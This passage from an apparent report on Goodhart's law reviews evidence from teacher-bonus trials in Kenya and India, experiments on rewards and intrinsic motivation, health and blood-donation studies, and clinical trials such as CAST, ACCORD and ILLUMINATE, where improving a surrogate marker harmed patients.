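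The teachers seem to have added these coaching sessions to their ordinary work. Their absence rate was about 20% before the programme and did not change. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils in both groups reported about the same amount. Glewwe and colleagues found none of the harm that would have appeared if coaching had displaced better teaching.

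In the year after the programme ended, the programme schools' lead on the prize formula almost vanished. They were still slightly ahead on the district exams, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether pupils had kept all of their gain or none of it. Even a gain in exam technique alone may have helped pupils, since the leaving exam determines who gets into which secondary school. But places were limited, so a pupil who won one through better technique may have taken it from another pupil.

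### Bonuses for teachers in India

*Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports a much more favourable result from a larger trial in 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher earned a bonus based on how much their own pupils improved in mathematics and language. In another 100, all teachers shared a bonus based on how much the whole school improved, and the other 100 had no bonuses. After three years, money was short, so a lottery chose half of the bonus schools to continue for another two years.

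The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement, and came to about 3% of a teacher's yearly pay. Pupils also sat tests in science and social studies, which did not count toward the bonus. In the first year, schools learned of these tests only a few days before, so teachers had little chance to prepare.

Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus finished well ahead of the control group in every subject (the figures are in standard deviations):

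| Subject | Did it count towards the bonus? | Lead over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.54 |
| Language | Yes | 0.35 |
| Science | No | 0.52 |
| Social studies | No | 0.30 |

A lead of 0.54 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. Gains were nearly as large in subjects without a bonus as in subjects with one. This fits the version of the multitask model in which work on one task makes the other easier. Learning, the underlying goal, rose above the baseline as far as these tests measure it.

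Before the five-year results, Glewwe and colleagues warned that exam technique might also help pupils in subjects without a bonus, because some questions in those subjects were multiple choice. Muralidharan examined this by comparing results by type of question. Pupils under the individual bonus did better on multiple-choice questions, on questions that required a written answer, and on questions that tested a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way. In mathematics, they gained about 9 percentage points on new questions and 10 on questions repeated from earlier years, so drilling on old papers explains little of the improvement.

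The trial has weaknesses. By the fifth year, 56% of the original pupils in the control schools and 51% in the individual-bonus schools were missing from the tests. The difference could be due to chance, and the pupils who left had similar earlier scores in both groups, but both losses are large. The five-year results also come from a single year group. Every outcome is an academic test, so the trial could have missed a decline in something like curiosity or music.

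It is less clear what the teachers did differently. They were absent as often as before, and observers saw no difference in their classrooms. In interviews, more of them said that they had set extra homework, given practice tests and helped weaker children. Kenyan teachers had made similar claims about homework, which their pupils' reports did not support. But the Indian interviewers asked an open question, and pupils tended to improve more if their teachers described more of these activities.

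The gains lasted as long as the bonuses did. Most of the analysis covers the schools that kept the bonuses for all five years, so it doesn't show whether pupils' or teachers' performance would have declined once the bonuses ended. The fifth-year results may understate the effect of a lasting programme, because the government transferred nearly 70% of the teachers that year and most of their replacements were new to the bonus.

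### Why the two trials may have differed

The trials differed in many ways at once, but India's group bonus is a useful intermediate case:

| | Kenya | India, group bonus | India, individual bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shared a reward | About six teachers | Typically three teachers | Nobody |
| How to earn it | Rank among the best schools | Improve by any amount | Improve by any amount |
| Average value, as a share of yearly pay | A little over 1% | About 3% | About 3% |
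| Results on tests that did not count | Level with control | Higher, but not clearly so by year five | Higher throughout |

(The Kenyan value is a rough calculation from the list of prizes and the share of schools that won.)

Sharing the reward probably explains part of the difference. Muralidharan found that the group bonus worked as well as the individual one in the first year but less well later, when pupils under the group bonus beat the control group only on repeated questions, a pattern similar to Kenya's. A teacher who shares a reward gets only part of the benefit of extra work and may leave it to colleagues. Glewwe and colleagues had suggested that weak, shared rewards lead teachers to do whatever raises the score with little effort, while strong individual ones may persuade them to teach better. The Indian comparison supports this and is the strongest evidence available on the question,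 because a lottery assigned the bonuses to schools. Within India, however, the group bonus did no worse in schools with more teachers, so the larger Kenyan groups may not have mattered much.

The Kenyan formula also offered an easier way to raise the metric, since bringing one more pupil into the exam room added about 25 points to the school's total for each subject. In India, from the third year, an absent pupil counted as five points below target, so bringing in a pupil who just met the target added only five. Kenyan teachers could therefore raise their school's total by talking to parents about the exam fee of about $2, whereas Indian teachers had to raise pupils' scores.

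Glewwe and colleagues also wondered whether a permanent programme would have encouraged teachers to invest in long-term learning. That explanation seems weaker, because the organisers in India also expected their experiment to last only two years at first, and pupils there were doing better in the subjects without a bonus from the start. Training could also explain the difference, since the bonuses in India had a larger effect among teachers with more training, who may have known better how to use the extra effort. However, neither trial compares training in the two countries.

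Both trials took place where teachers were doing much less than they could. On a given day, about a fifth of teachers in the Kenyan schools and about a quarter in Indian government schools were absent. Teachers could respond to a bonus by using idle time before they took any effort away from good teaching, so the multitask model gives little reason to expect harm in these settings. Results from the United States were less favourable. Muralidharan cites experiments with teacher bonuses in New York and Tennessee that found no effect on achievement, which gives no evidence of either harm or much extra effort. Hong and colleagues report that when Fryer and Holden paid pupils directly for their academic work, low-achieving pupils did worse in areas the payment didn't cover, while high-achieving pupils did not.

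## Experiments on payment, measurement and intrinsic motivation

A teacher who stays late to help a struggling pupil usually does so because she wants to. Psychologists call the wish to do a task for its own sake intrinsic motivation. In the multitask model, this motivation is fixed, but psychologists have long suspected that a bonus can weaken it. They usually call this the undermining effect rather than crowding out.

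### When crowding out lowers performance

In the simplest version of the theory, effort has two parts:

effort = what the person would do unrewarded + what the reward adds.

Crowding out shrinks the first part. Suppose a teacher gives struggling pupils five hours of unpaid help a week, and the school then starts to pay for this help, which adds three hours. The table shows her weekly hours if the payment also costs the school some of her goodwill (the numbers are invented):

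| Goodwill lost | Before the payment | During the payment | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| One hour | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Four hours | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If she loses one hour's worth of goodwill, the school gets more help than the baseline while it pays and less if it stops. Her hours fall below the baseline during the payment only if she loses more than the three hours that the payment adds. So an experiment that measures motivation after a reward has ended can find real crowding out but provide little evidence about a school that intends to keep paying permanently. The table also assumes that goodwill never grows back, which long follow-ups would need to test.

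The teacher's goodwill probably also supports unpaid work, such as listening to a pupil who has trouble at home, and no payment makes up for the lost goodwill there. Paid help could then rise from five hours to seven while the unpaid work declined, and a school that looked only at paid hours would see an improvement. Crowding out could therefore lead to the most troublesome outcome described by the strong claim, in which the metric goes up while the goal gets worse.

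### Why a reward might weaken the wish

The older of the two main explanations is about autonomy. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) traces it to the psychologist Richard de Charms, who wrote in 1968 that people like to feel they are the origin of what they do, and dislike feeling like a pawn. A person who solves puzzles for fun sees herself as the cause. Once somebody pays her for each solution, she may come to see the money as the cause, and then she has no reason to continue when the payments stop.

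Edward Deci, later joined by Richard Ryan, turned this into cognitive evaluation theory. On their account, every reward has a controlling aspect, which weakens intrinsic motivation by making people feel pushed, and an informational aspect, which strengthens it by showing them how well they are doing. A dollar for each solved puzzle is mostly controlling, while sincere praise is mostly informational. Paying people just to turn up should do little damage, because the payment doesn't control what they do after arriving.

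The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave a different explanation in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), in which the person offering the reward gives something away:

1. An employer knows something that the worker doesn't, such as how tedious a job is or how likely the worker is to succeed at it.
2. An employer who expects the worker to dislike the job, or who doubts the worker, has more reason to offer a bonus.
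3. The worker understands this, and so takes the offer of a bonus as bad news about the job or about the employer's confidence in her.
4. While the bonus lasts, the money offsets the bad news. When it ends, only the bad news remains.

In this model, rewards therefore encourage the worker weakly in the short run and discourage them in the long run. This happens because the worker draws a sensible conclusion from what the employer does, and it doesn't depend on any special need for autonomy.

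The signalling and autonomy accounts often make the same predictions, but they differ about experienced workers. On the signalling account, a teacher of twenty years learns little about the job from a bonus because she already knows whether she likes teaching, though she may still infer that the head teacher doesn't trust her. On the autonomy account, she could feel controlled by the bonus however well she knows the work. The signalling account also implies that a reward should do less harm if the person offering it plainly has no inside knowledge or is legally required to offer it to everyone.

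### Deci's puzzle experiments

Deci published the first well-known experiments on people in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). At the time, most psychologists expected a reward to increase a behaviour, and the behaviour to gradually return to its old level after the reward stopped. Deci predicted that it would fall below that level.

In one of Deci's experiments, 24 students came to a laboratory on three days to assemble blocks into shapes shown in drawings, a kind of puzzle most people enjoy. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext and told the student to do anything they liked. The room had magazines and more puzzles. A hidden observer timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles, and Deci used this time as the measure of intrinsic motivation. On the second day, half of the students earned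 a dollar for every puzzle they solved. On the third day, Deci told these students that there was not enough money to pay them again.

Both groups spent less free time on the puzzles on the third day than on the first, and the drop was larger among those who had earned money. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it.

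In another experiment, Deci posed as a supervisor at a student newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. One team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then heard that the money had run out. The team that was never paid kept getting faster over the following weeks, while the other hardly improved and tended to be absent more. Deci treated speed as a sign of motivation, but a headline written quickly isn't necessarily a good one. With only two teams, any other difference between them could also explain the result. The paid team didn't become slower than it had been before, so the experiment shows that payment did harm only if the other team is a fair guide to how the paid team would have done without it.

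A third experiment used the puzzles again, with praise instead of money. Students who heard that they had done very well stayed interested, while the control group became less interested.

Ryan and colleagues write that these results were so shaky that a paper reporting them would very likely not be published today. They acknowledge that the samples were too small, the groups differed from the start, and arts and technical students seemed to respond differently to praise. This criticism is more credible coming from Richard Ryan, who built the wider theory with Deci, than it would be from a critic of the theory.

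Later experiments gave the effect firmer support. In 1972 Deci found, as his theory predicts, that paying people for solving puzzles reduced their interest but paying them for showing up did not. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, those children spent less of their free time drawing than children who had received no award. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation* points out that the researchers had chosen roughly the half of the children who were keenest on drawing, so the finding applies to children who had a lot of interest to lose.

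Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found the same pattern in toddlers of about 20 months, who readily pick up things an adult has dropped. Each time they helped, some toddlers received a cube that worked a jingling toy. When the cubes stopped, those toddlers helped less than toddlers who had earlier received only thanks or no response. The result is some evidence against the signalling account, because a toddler seems unlikely to work out what the adult's offer reveals about the job.

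Kou Murayama and colleagues ran a more careful version in 2010 with a stopwatch game that people enjoyed. One group knew it would earn money for good timing. The other received a comparable sum as a surprise at the end, so both groups were paid, but only the first expected it. The group that had played for money later chose to play less than the other group. In a further session without performance pay, it also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to reward.

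Disappointment could explain part of these results. Deci's students had earned a dollar a puzzle and then learned that they would no longer be paid, and feeling short-changed may be enough to make someone stop doing the puzzles. An employer who ends a bonus would face the same reaction, so the harm is real, but it would come from ending the payment and might soon pass.

### What the meta-analyses dispute

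By the mid-1990s psychologists had published about a hundred experiments of this kind and had begun to argue about their combined results. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the experiments in 1994 and found that rewards did not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. After several critics objected, *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) defended the result and argued that rewards did harm only under a narrow set of conditions that were easy to avoid.

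Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan answered in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. Ryan and colleagues say it uncovered wrong numbers and misclassified experiments in the work of Cameron's group. It gave these average effects on interesting tasks, in standard deviations:

| Reward | Free time spent on the task | Interest people reported |
|---|---|---|
| For doing the task at all | −0.40 | −0.15 |
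| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | No clear effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect of −0.40 is a moderate loss, which would put the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of people without a reward. The figures in the last column are smaller, so people who stop working on a puzzle may not think less of it.

Cameron's group published a further meta-analysis in 2001, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. It found that rewards reduced intrinsic motivation on interesting tasks when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. When rewards were closely tied to performance, intrinsic motivation either rose or stayed level with that of people who got no reward. On dull tasks, rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on them. In *The pervasive negative effects of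 rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) judged this analysis from Cameron's early description of it, and thought it appeared to repeat the errors of her group's first three meta-analyses.

Both camps find that praise helps intrinsic motivation and that a promised prize for merely doing something enjoyable tends to hurt it. Cameron's group concludes that rewards are not harmful "in general", but an overall average depends on which experiments psychologists ran. If half of them had used praise on dull tasks, the average would look excellent, but it wouldn't help a manager decide whether to pay people for work they already enjoy. Deci and colleagues have the stronger argument, because people have little intrinsic motivation to lose on a dull task, and mixing dull tasks with interesting ones hides the harm to motivation on the interesting ones.

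The two sides still disagree about rewards for doing well, which are the rewards most like a target. One side puts the effect at −0.28 and the other at zero or better. Part of the gap may come from what happens to people who fall short. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found the largest loss of intrinsic motivation among people who received less than the full reward because they had not performed well enough. Many laboratory experiments pay everyone in full, whereas many people miss out under an ordinary bonus scheme, as they did in the Chinese factories.

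These meta-analyses bear only indirectly on the strong claim, even if Deci's side is right on every point. Nearly all the experiments use simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, as *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation* notes, and many of the participants were young children. The experiments also measure what people do after the reward has ended. Their results are therefore a concern for a school that wants children to read for pleasure in their free time, but much less so for a warehouse that plans to keep paying workers to pack boxes.

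The sceptical review *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation More Smoke Than Fire* (2013) lists the competing theories in a table. According to the table, rewards can strengthen intrinsic motivation under certain conditions even in self-determination theory, the broader theory that grew out of Deci's work. Both sides now accept, then, that rewards don't always do harm, and they disagree about how often the harmful conditions occur at work.

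### Performance instead of free time

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined forty years of research from schools, workplaces and sport to see how intrinsic motivation and incentives each relate to performance. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they also had an incentive. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

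They also found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less strongly when a reward depended directly on performance. They describe this as crowding out, but it doesn't mean that performance fell. In an office of ten clerks, for example, five might love the job and five might be bored by it. Without a bonus, the first five would do far more work. A large bonus might get all ten working as hard as they can. Love of the job would then no longer predict who does the most, even though the office as a whole would be performing better than ever.

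Most of this evidence is also correlational. People may enjoy a task because they are good at it, in which case reducing their enjoyment would not necessarily make them worse at it. Still, the split between quality and quantity fits the other evidence on effort. Employers usually find quantity easier to measure, so they will tend to reward quantity, which incentives improve, and may not notice what happens to quality, which depends more on the worker's own interest.

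### Small payments and fines

Two experiments by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), give direct evidence that a reward can lower performance while it is still in place. In one, Israeli university students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. All received a fixed sum for taking part, and some also earned money for each right answer. Students with no extra payment got about 28 right on average. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per right answer, a few American cents, got about 23, and those who earned one or three shekels got 34 or 35.

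In the other experiment, pairs of school pupils collected money for charity from door to door. Some worked for nothing, and others could keep a reward worth 1% or 10% of what they raised, which the researchers paid so that the charity lost nothing:

| Reward | Average collected by a pair, in shekels |
|---|---|
| None | 239 |
| 1% | 154 |
| 10% | 219 |

Pupils offered the 1% reward collected clearly less than the baseline, even though no reward had been withdrawn. Both explanations of crowding out can account for this. A pupil collecting for charity may feel less like a volunteer once there is a commission, and may also take a tiny commission as a sign that the organisers don't think much of the work.

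This is the opposite of the pattern Sohl-Dickstein described, in which mild optimisation helps and hard optimisation does harm. Here the weakest incentive produced the worst results, and a stronger one recovered most or all of the loss. An organisation that cautiously started with a small reward would have chosen the most harmful amount.

These experiments also differ from a typical Goodhart case in that the researchers paid for the goal itself. The charity wanted money and the pupils earned a share of what they collected, so the metric and the goal fell together. Comparing the takings was therefore enough to show that the 1% commission had backfired, whereas a school that pays for test scores may see only that the scores went up.

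Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six centres began fining parents ten shekels, then less than three dollars, for a delay of more than ten minutes. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

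Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen to a parent who was often late, and learned from the fine that the worst penalty was ten shekels. Only the first explanation involves a change in what parents wanted, but both explain why the lateness persisted, since removing a fine restores neither the guilt nor the uncertainty.

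The experiment has become almost as popular as the cobra story, but unlike the story it has a control group and measures the goal directly. It covers ten centres in one city, tests a single small fine, and follows parents for only about a month after the fine ended. A fine of a hundred shekels might well have got parents to arrive on time, which would fit the finding that small payments do worse than larger ones.

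### Very large stakes

Dan Ariely, Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar tested very large payments in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009). They recruited 87 people in rural India to play six games that tested memory, concentration or dexterity. Depending on their group, players could win up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees on each game. A player in the 400-rupee group who did very well in every game could earn about as much as a typical local person spent in half a year. That group performed worst, while the other two did about equally well.

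The most likely cause is pressure. Someone thinking about half a year's spending while trying to remember a string of digits will probably remember fewer of them. In another experiment by the same researchers, a very large payment made American students faster at tapping two keys but worse at adding up numbers, which also suggests pressure. Students who had lost interest would presumably have tapped more slowly too. Lost intrinsic motivation is therefore a poor explanation, although writers often cite the paper as evidence of crowding out.

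This is a fall from the peak, in the sense used for the school district. All three Indian groups played for money, so the experiment cannot show whether the players with the most at stake did worse than they would have without payment. Also, few jobs make half a year's income depend on a few minutes' work. Perhaps the closest everyday case is a school-leaving exam that decides a pupil's future in an afternoon.

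### Health workers in the Congo

A trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested performance pay in public health care. It covered 152 health facilities in 96 sub-districts of Haut-Katanga, according to *The Impact of Fee-for-Service Schemes on Health Service Utilization*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Some facilities were paid for the services they provided, and others received fixed payments. The metric was the use of health services, and the goal was better health.

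*Money for Nothing* (Huillery and Seban, 2017) reports that paying by service did not raise the metric, the use of services. Compared with fixed payments, it slightly reduced the use of treatment and postnatal care, and newborn babies' health was also slightly worse. The published version, *Financial Incentives, Efforts, and Performances in the Health Sector* (Huillery and Seban, 2021), again reports a slight drop in the use of services.

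This trial provides some of the best evidence for the strong claim of any experiment on pay, because it measured health separately from the services being rewarded. But the comparison facilities received money too, so the trial shows that tying money to services did worse than simply handing it over. It doesn't show that the facilities would have been better off without the money.

Crowding out does not seem to explain the drop in services, although an earlier version of the study, *Performance-Based Financing, Motivation and Final Output in the Health Sector*, gives some support for it. The paper reports that health workers' motivation shifted from intrinsic to extrinsic, but also that they put more effort into the rewarded activities and no less into the others. If lost motivation had caused the drop, effort should have fallen somewhere. The extra effort did not increase services, and the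 facilities' revenue fell. The paper suggests that staff lacked the capacity to turn effort into results. For example, a nurse can hold more clinics but can't make patients come.

In the Congo trial, motivation changed in the way the theory predicts and results got slightly worse, but the change in motivation probably did not cause the decline in results. There was also no sign that the change in motivation harmed the unrewarded work, where crowding out should have been most visible.

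### Payment for blood

Crowding out ought to be easy to find in blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would drive away people who gave out of altruism and attract people with health problems to hide, making the blood supply smaller and less safe.

In a 2008 study, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested whether payment makes people less willing to give blood. They invited 262 students in Sweden to take the health examination that new donors need, and offered some of them 50 kronor (about seven dollars) to do so. The offer reduced the share of women who agreed from about 52% to 30%, but made no clear difference among men. When women could give the 50 kronor to charity, the share recovered fully, which suggests that they objected to looking as if they had come for the money.

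Most field studies of real blood donations have found that rewards increase them. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed 19 different rewards, including gift cards, T-shirts and time off work, in the journal *Science* in 2013. Eighteen had increased donations and one had made no difference. A meta-analysis by Claudia Niza and colleagues in the same year found no clear effect. Neither review supports Titmuss's prediction that rewards would reduce the supply.

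The reviews may overstate the benefits of rewards. Lacetera and colleagues studied thousands of American Red Cross blood drives and found that a substantial part of the extra blood at drives with gifts came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive. An organiser who looked only at their own drive would therefore overestimate how much a gift had added to the total supply. This fits the weak claim very well, though the total supply still rose.

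Most of these rewards were small gifts rather than cash for blood, and donors may see a T-shirt as thanks. This fits the autonomy account, in which a token of appreciation does not control people. It also means that the field evidence has not really tested Titmuss's greatest fear, a market in blood.

The economists Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce examined the original question in a field test with paid work, *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (2022), and found little sign of crowding out. This result and the blood studies make it unlikely that payment routinely lowers performance below the baseline. The experiments that find such a fall involve very small sums, or a favour people had been doing out of decency.

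### Measurement without payment

These experiments all combine counting with a reward, so they can't show whether counting alone affects motivation. The marketing researcher Jordan Etkin separated the two in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), which reports six experiments with enjoyable activities such as colouring, walking and reading. Some participants could see a running count of how much they had done, but nobody earned more for a higher count.

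People who saw the count walked further or read more pages, but they enjoyed the activity less and were less inclined to continue once it had become optional. Etkin's explanation is that a number draws attention to output, which makes a pastime feel like work. This differs from surrogation, since a walker can know that steps are not the point and still enjoy the walk less because they counted them.

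The autonomy account can explain this if being measured feels like being supervised. The signalling account explains it less easily, because a pedometer offers no reward that could lead a walker to infer something about the walk. So Bénabou and Tirole's model may be right about bonuses but not account for all the effects of measurement on people.

Whether the count made the goal worse depends on why people walk. For people who walk for pleasure, it did, because they took more steps but enjoyed walking less than they would have without a counter. For people who walk for their heart, the extra steps are a gain for as long as they last. The experiments were too short to show whether the loss of enjoyment would eventually cancel that gain. Longer trials of activity trackers give some reassurance. Ty Ferguson and colleagues summarised dozens of reviews of such trials in *The Lancet Digital Health*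 in 2022 and concluded that trackers get people to move more and that the benefit persists. But many people in those trials had a medical reason to exercise, and they may never have thought of their daily walk as fun.

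## Clinical trials that improved a marker and harmed patients

Clinical trials can test the strong claim without rewarding anybody for improving the metric. Doctors often treat a marker, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, mainly because it predicts illness and death. The marker is the metric, and a longer or better life is the goal. Researchers call the marker a surrogate endpoint when they use it to judge a treatment instead of measuring what happens to patients. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) quotes a definition that contrasts a surrogate endpoint with how a patient "feels, functions or survives".

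A large drug trial has most of what is needed to test the strong claim. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo, which gives them a baseline, and they count deaths separately from the marker that the drug is meant to improve. Survival is a large part of the goal, though a patient might accept a slightly higher risk of dying to be able to climb the stairs. It also can't be raised by drilling, as a test score can.

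Researchers stopped treatment early in three famous trials because more patients were dying in the group with the better marker.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. According to Fleming and DeMets, people with ventricular arrhythmia are almost four times as likely to die of heart trouble. Doctors therefore expected that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs that suppress them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients with life-threatening or very troublesome arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although no trial had yet shown whether they reduced deaths.

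The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients who had few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients (*Preliminary report*, 1989). They then randomly assigned either a drug or a placebo to only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so CAST tested the drugs on people in whom they were known to improve the marker.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about five extra deaths for every hundred patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs because of these deaths. They continued testing moricizine in a second trial, but stopped that one too when more patients died on the drug.

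The investigators did not know exactly how the drugs killed people. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* points out that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but more often fatal. So the drugs may have removed fairly harmless extra beats while making the heart less able to survive these events, a harm that counting extra beats would not detect.

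*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to heart conditions that CAST had not studied. Multiplying the trial's five extra deaths per hundred by the 200,000 users would be a similar mistake, because the FDA had approved the drugs for people with more dangerous arrhythmias than the trial's patients had, and those people may have had more to gain.

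### Lowering blood glucose

People with type 2 diabetes have more heart attacks and strokes if their HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over the past few months, is higher. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to a normal level would help. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on the trial's 10,251 patients, who had an average age of 62 and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in one group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other. Within a year, median HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 6.4% under intensive treatment and to 7.5% under standard treatment.

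The researchers ended intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. This is weaker evidence than CAST's. The best estimate is a 22% higher risk of death, but the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 1% to 46%. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined were slightly less common under intensive treatment, though the difference could be due to chance.

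CAST compared a drug with a placebo and found a fall below the baseline, meaning that patients given the drug did worse than those given the placebo. ACCORD had no untreated group, so it shows only a fall from the peak. Its patients did worse when doctors tried harder to lower HbA1c, but this result is not a reason to leave diabetes untreated. Doctors in the standard group aimed to keep HbA1c within a range and reduced treatment if it stayed below 7.0%. This is close to Manheim's suggestion of using a metric as a standard to meet instead of a number to maximise.

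The cause of the excess deaths remains unknown. Hypoglycaemia, in which blood glucose falls dangerously low, is an obvious possible cause, since severe episodes affected about 16% of the intensive group and 5% of the standard group. But NEJM Journal Watch reports that few of the deaths were attributable to hypoglycaemia, and MDedge reports that neither it nor any particular drug clearly explained the excess. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that among patients who had suffered a severe episode, the yearly death rate was higher in the standard group.

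Two similar trials had different results. The figures come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, and each pair gives intensive treatment first:

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached | 6.4% v 7.5% | 6.4% v 7.0% | 6.9% v 8.4% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 16.2% v 5.1% | 2.7% v 1.0% | 21.1% v 9.9% |
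| Deaths under intensive treatment | 22% higher | 7% lower (could be chance) | 6.5% higher (could be chance) |

Patients in ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c as those in ACCORD with no sign of extra deaths, so an HbA1c of 6.4% is probably not dangerous in itself. The harm in ACCORD more likely came from how doctors lowered HbA1c, or how far they had to lower it in people who were already quite ill.

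The harm also faded. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) followed 8,601 of the patients after they returned to ordinary care. About nine years after the trial began, the two groups no longer differed clearly in deaths from all causes, although cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the intensive-treatment group. A reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, argues that the treatment protected patients, after adjusting for those who switched treatments. That adjustment needs further assumptions, so the result carries less weight than the plain count of deaths, but ACCORD is clearly the least secure evidence of the three trials.

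### Raising HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL, often called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes the ILLUMINATE trial, which tested the drug in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug; 7,533 also took torcetrapib, and the other 7,534 took a placebo.

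Torcetrapib improved both kinds of cholesterol. After a year, HDL had risen by 34.2 mg/dl (about 72%) with torcetrapib and by 0.5 mg/dl with placebo. LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 21.5 mg/dl with torcetrapib and hardly changed with placebo.

The trial was meant to last four and a half years, but its safety monitoring board recommended stopping it after a median follow-up of 550 days. By then 1.2% of the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 0.8% of the placebo group, or roughly 90 people against 60. Heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events were also more common, at 6.2% against 5.0%. This is another case in which the treated group did worse than the baseline group, which here took atorvastatin alone.

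Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone and lowered potassium, none of which a cholesterol test measures. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* attributes the harm to the hormonal effect, which does not depend on blocking CETP. Blood pressure alone is a poor explanation, because patients with larger rises were less likely to die than those with smaller ones (0.9% against 1.5%). Patients whose potassium fell more, however, were more likely to die. Researchers made both comparisons after the trial and not between randomised groups, so the results can suggest a cause but not establish one.

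*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical review, questions whether side effects can explain the whole result. It calculates that the change in HDL should have cut deaths by 75% and the change in LDL by 25%, so side effects would have had to increase deaths by about 125% to produce the outcome. An increase that large does seem implausible, but the calculation assumes that raising HDL saves lives. If HDL is mostly a sign of good health rather than a cause, there was little benefit to cancel out, and a moderate side effect would be enough to explain the result. The review's evidence on dalcetrapib, another drug that blocks CETP, supports this view of HDL, because the drug did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths.

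If so, raising HDL with torcetrapib brought little or no benefit, which fits the weak claim, and the drug's other effects harmed patients, which made the strong claim true as well.

### Harm without incentives

The strong claim can be true even where human incentives play no part, as in these trials. Nobody gamed the marker, lost interest in a task or neglected one part of a job for another. The markers did improve, with extra heartbeats becoming rarer in CAST and HDL rising in ILLUMINATE. In both trials, the harm almost certainly came from drug effects that the marker did not capture, and the same is likely but unproven in ACCORD. The trials fit what Manheim and Garrabrant call the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which an intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal.

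### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name "surrogate paradox" to a situation in which three things are true at once:

- The treatment improves the marker.
- A better marker improves the outcome.
- The treatment makes the outcome worse.

A treatment can improve a marker and still harm patients, even when the marker meets the usual formal criteria for a good surrogate. This is called the surrogate paradox. The term originally applied to markers that affect the outcome, but later writers also use it when a better marker is only correlated with a better outcome, as with HDL cholesterol.

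The paradox is easiest to understand by splitting a treatment's effect into two parts:

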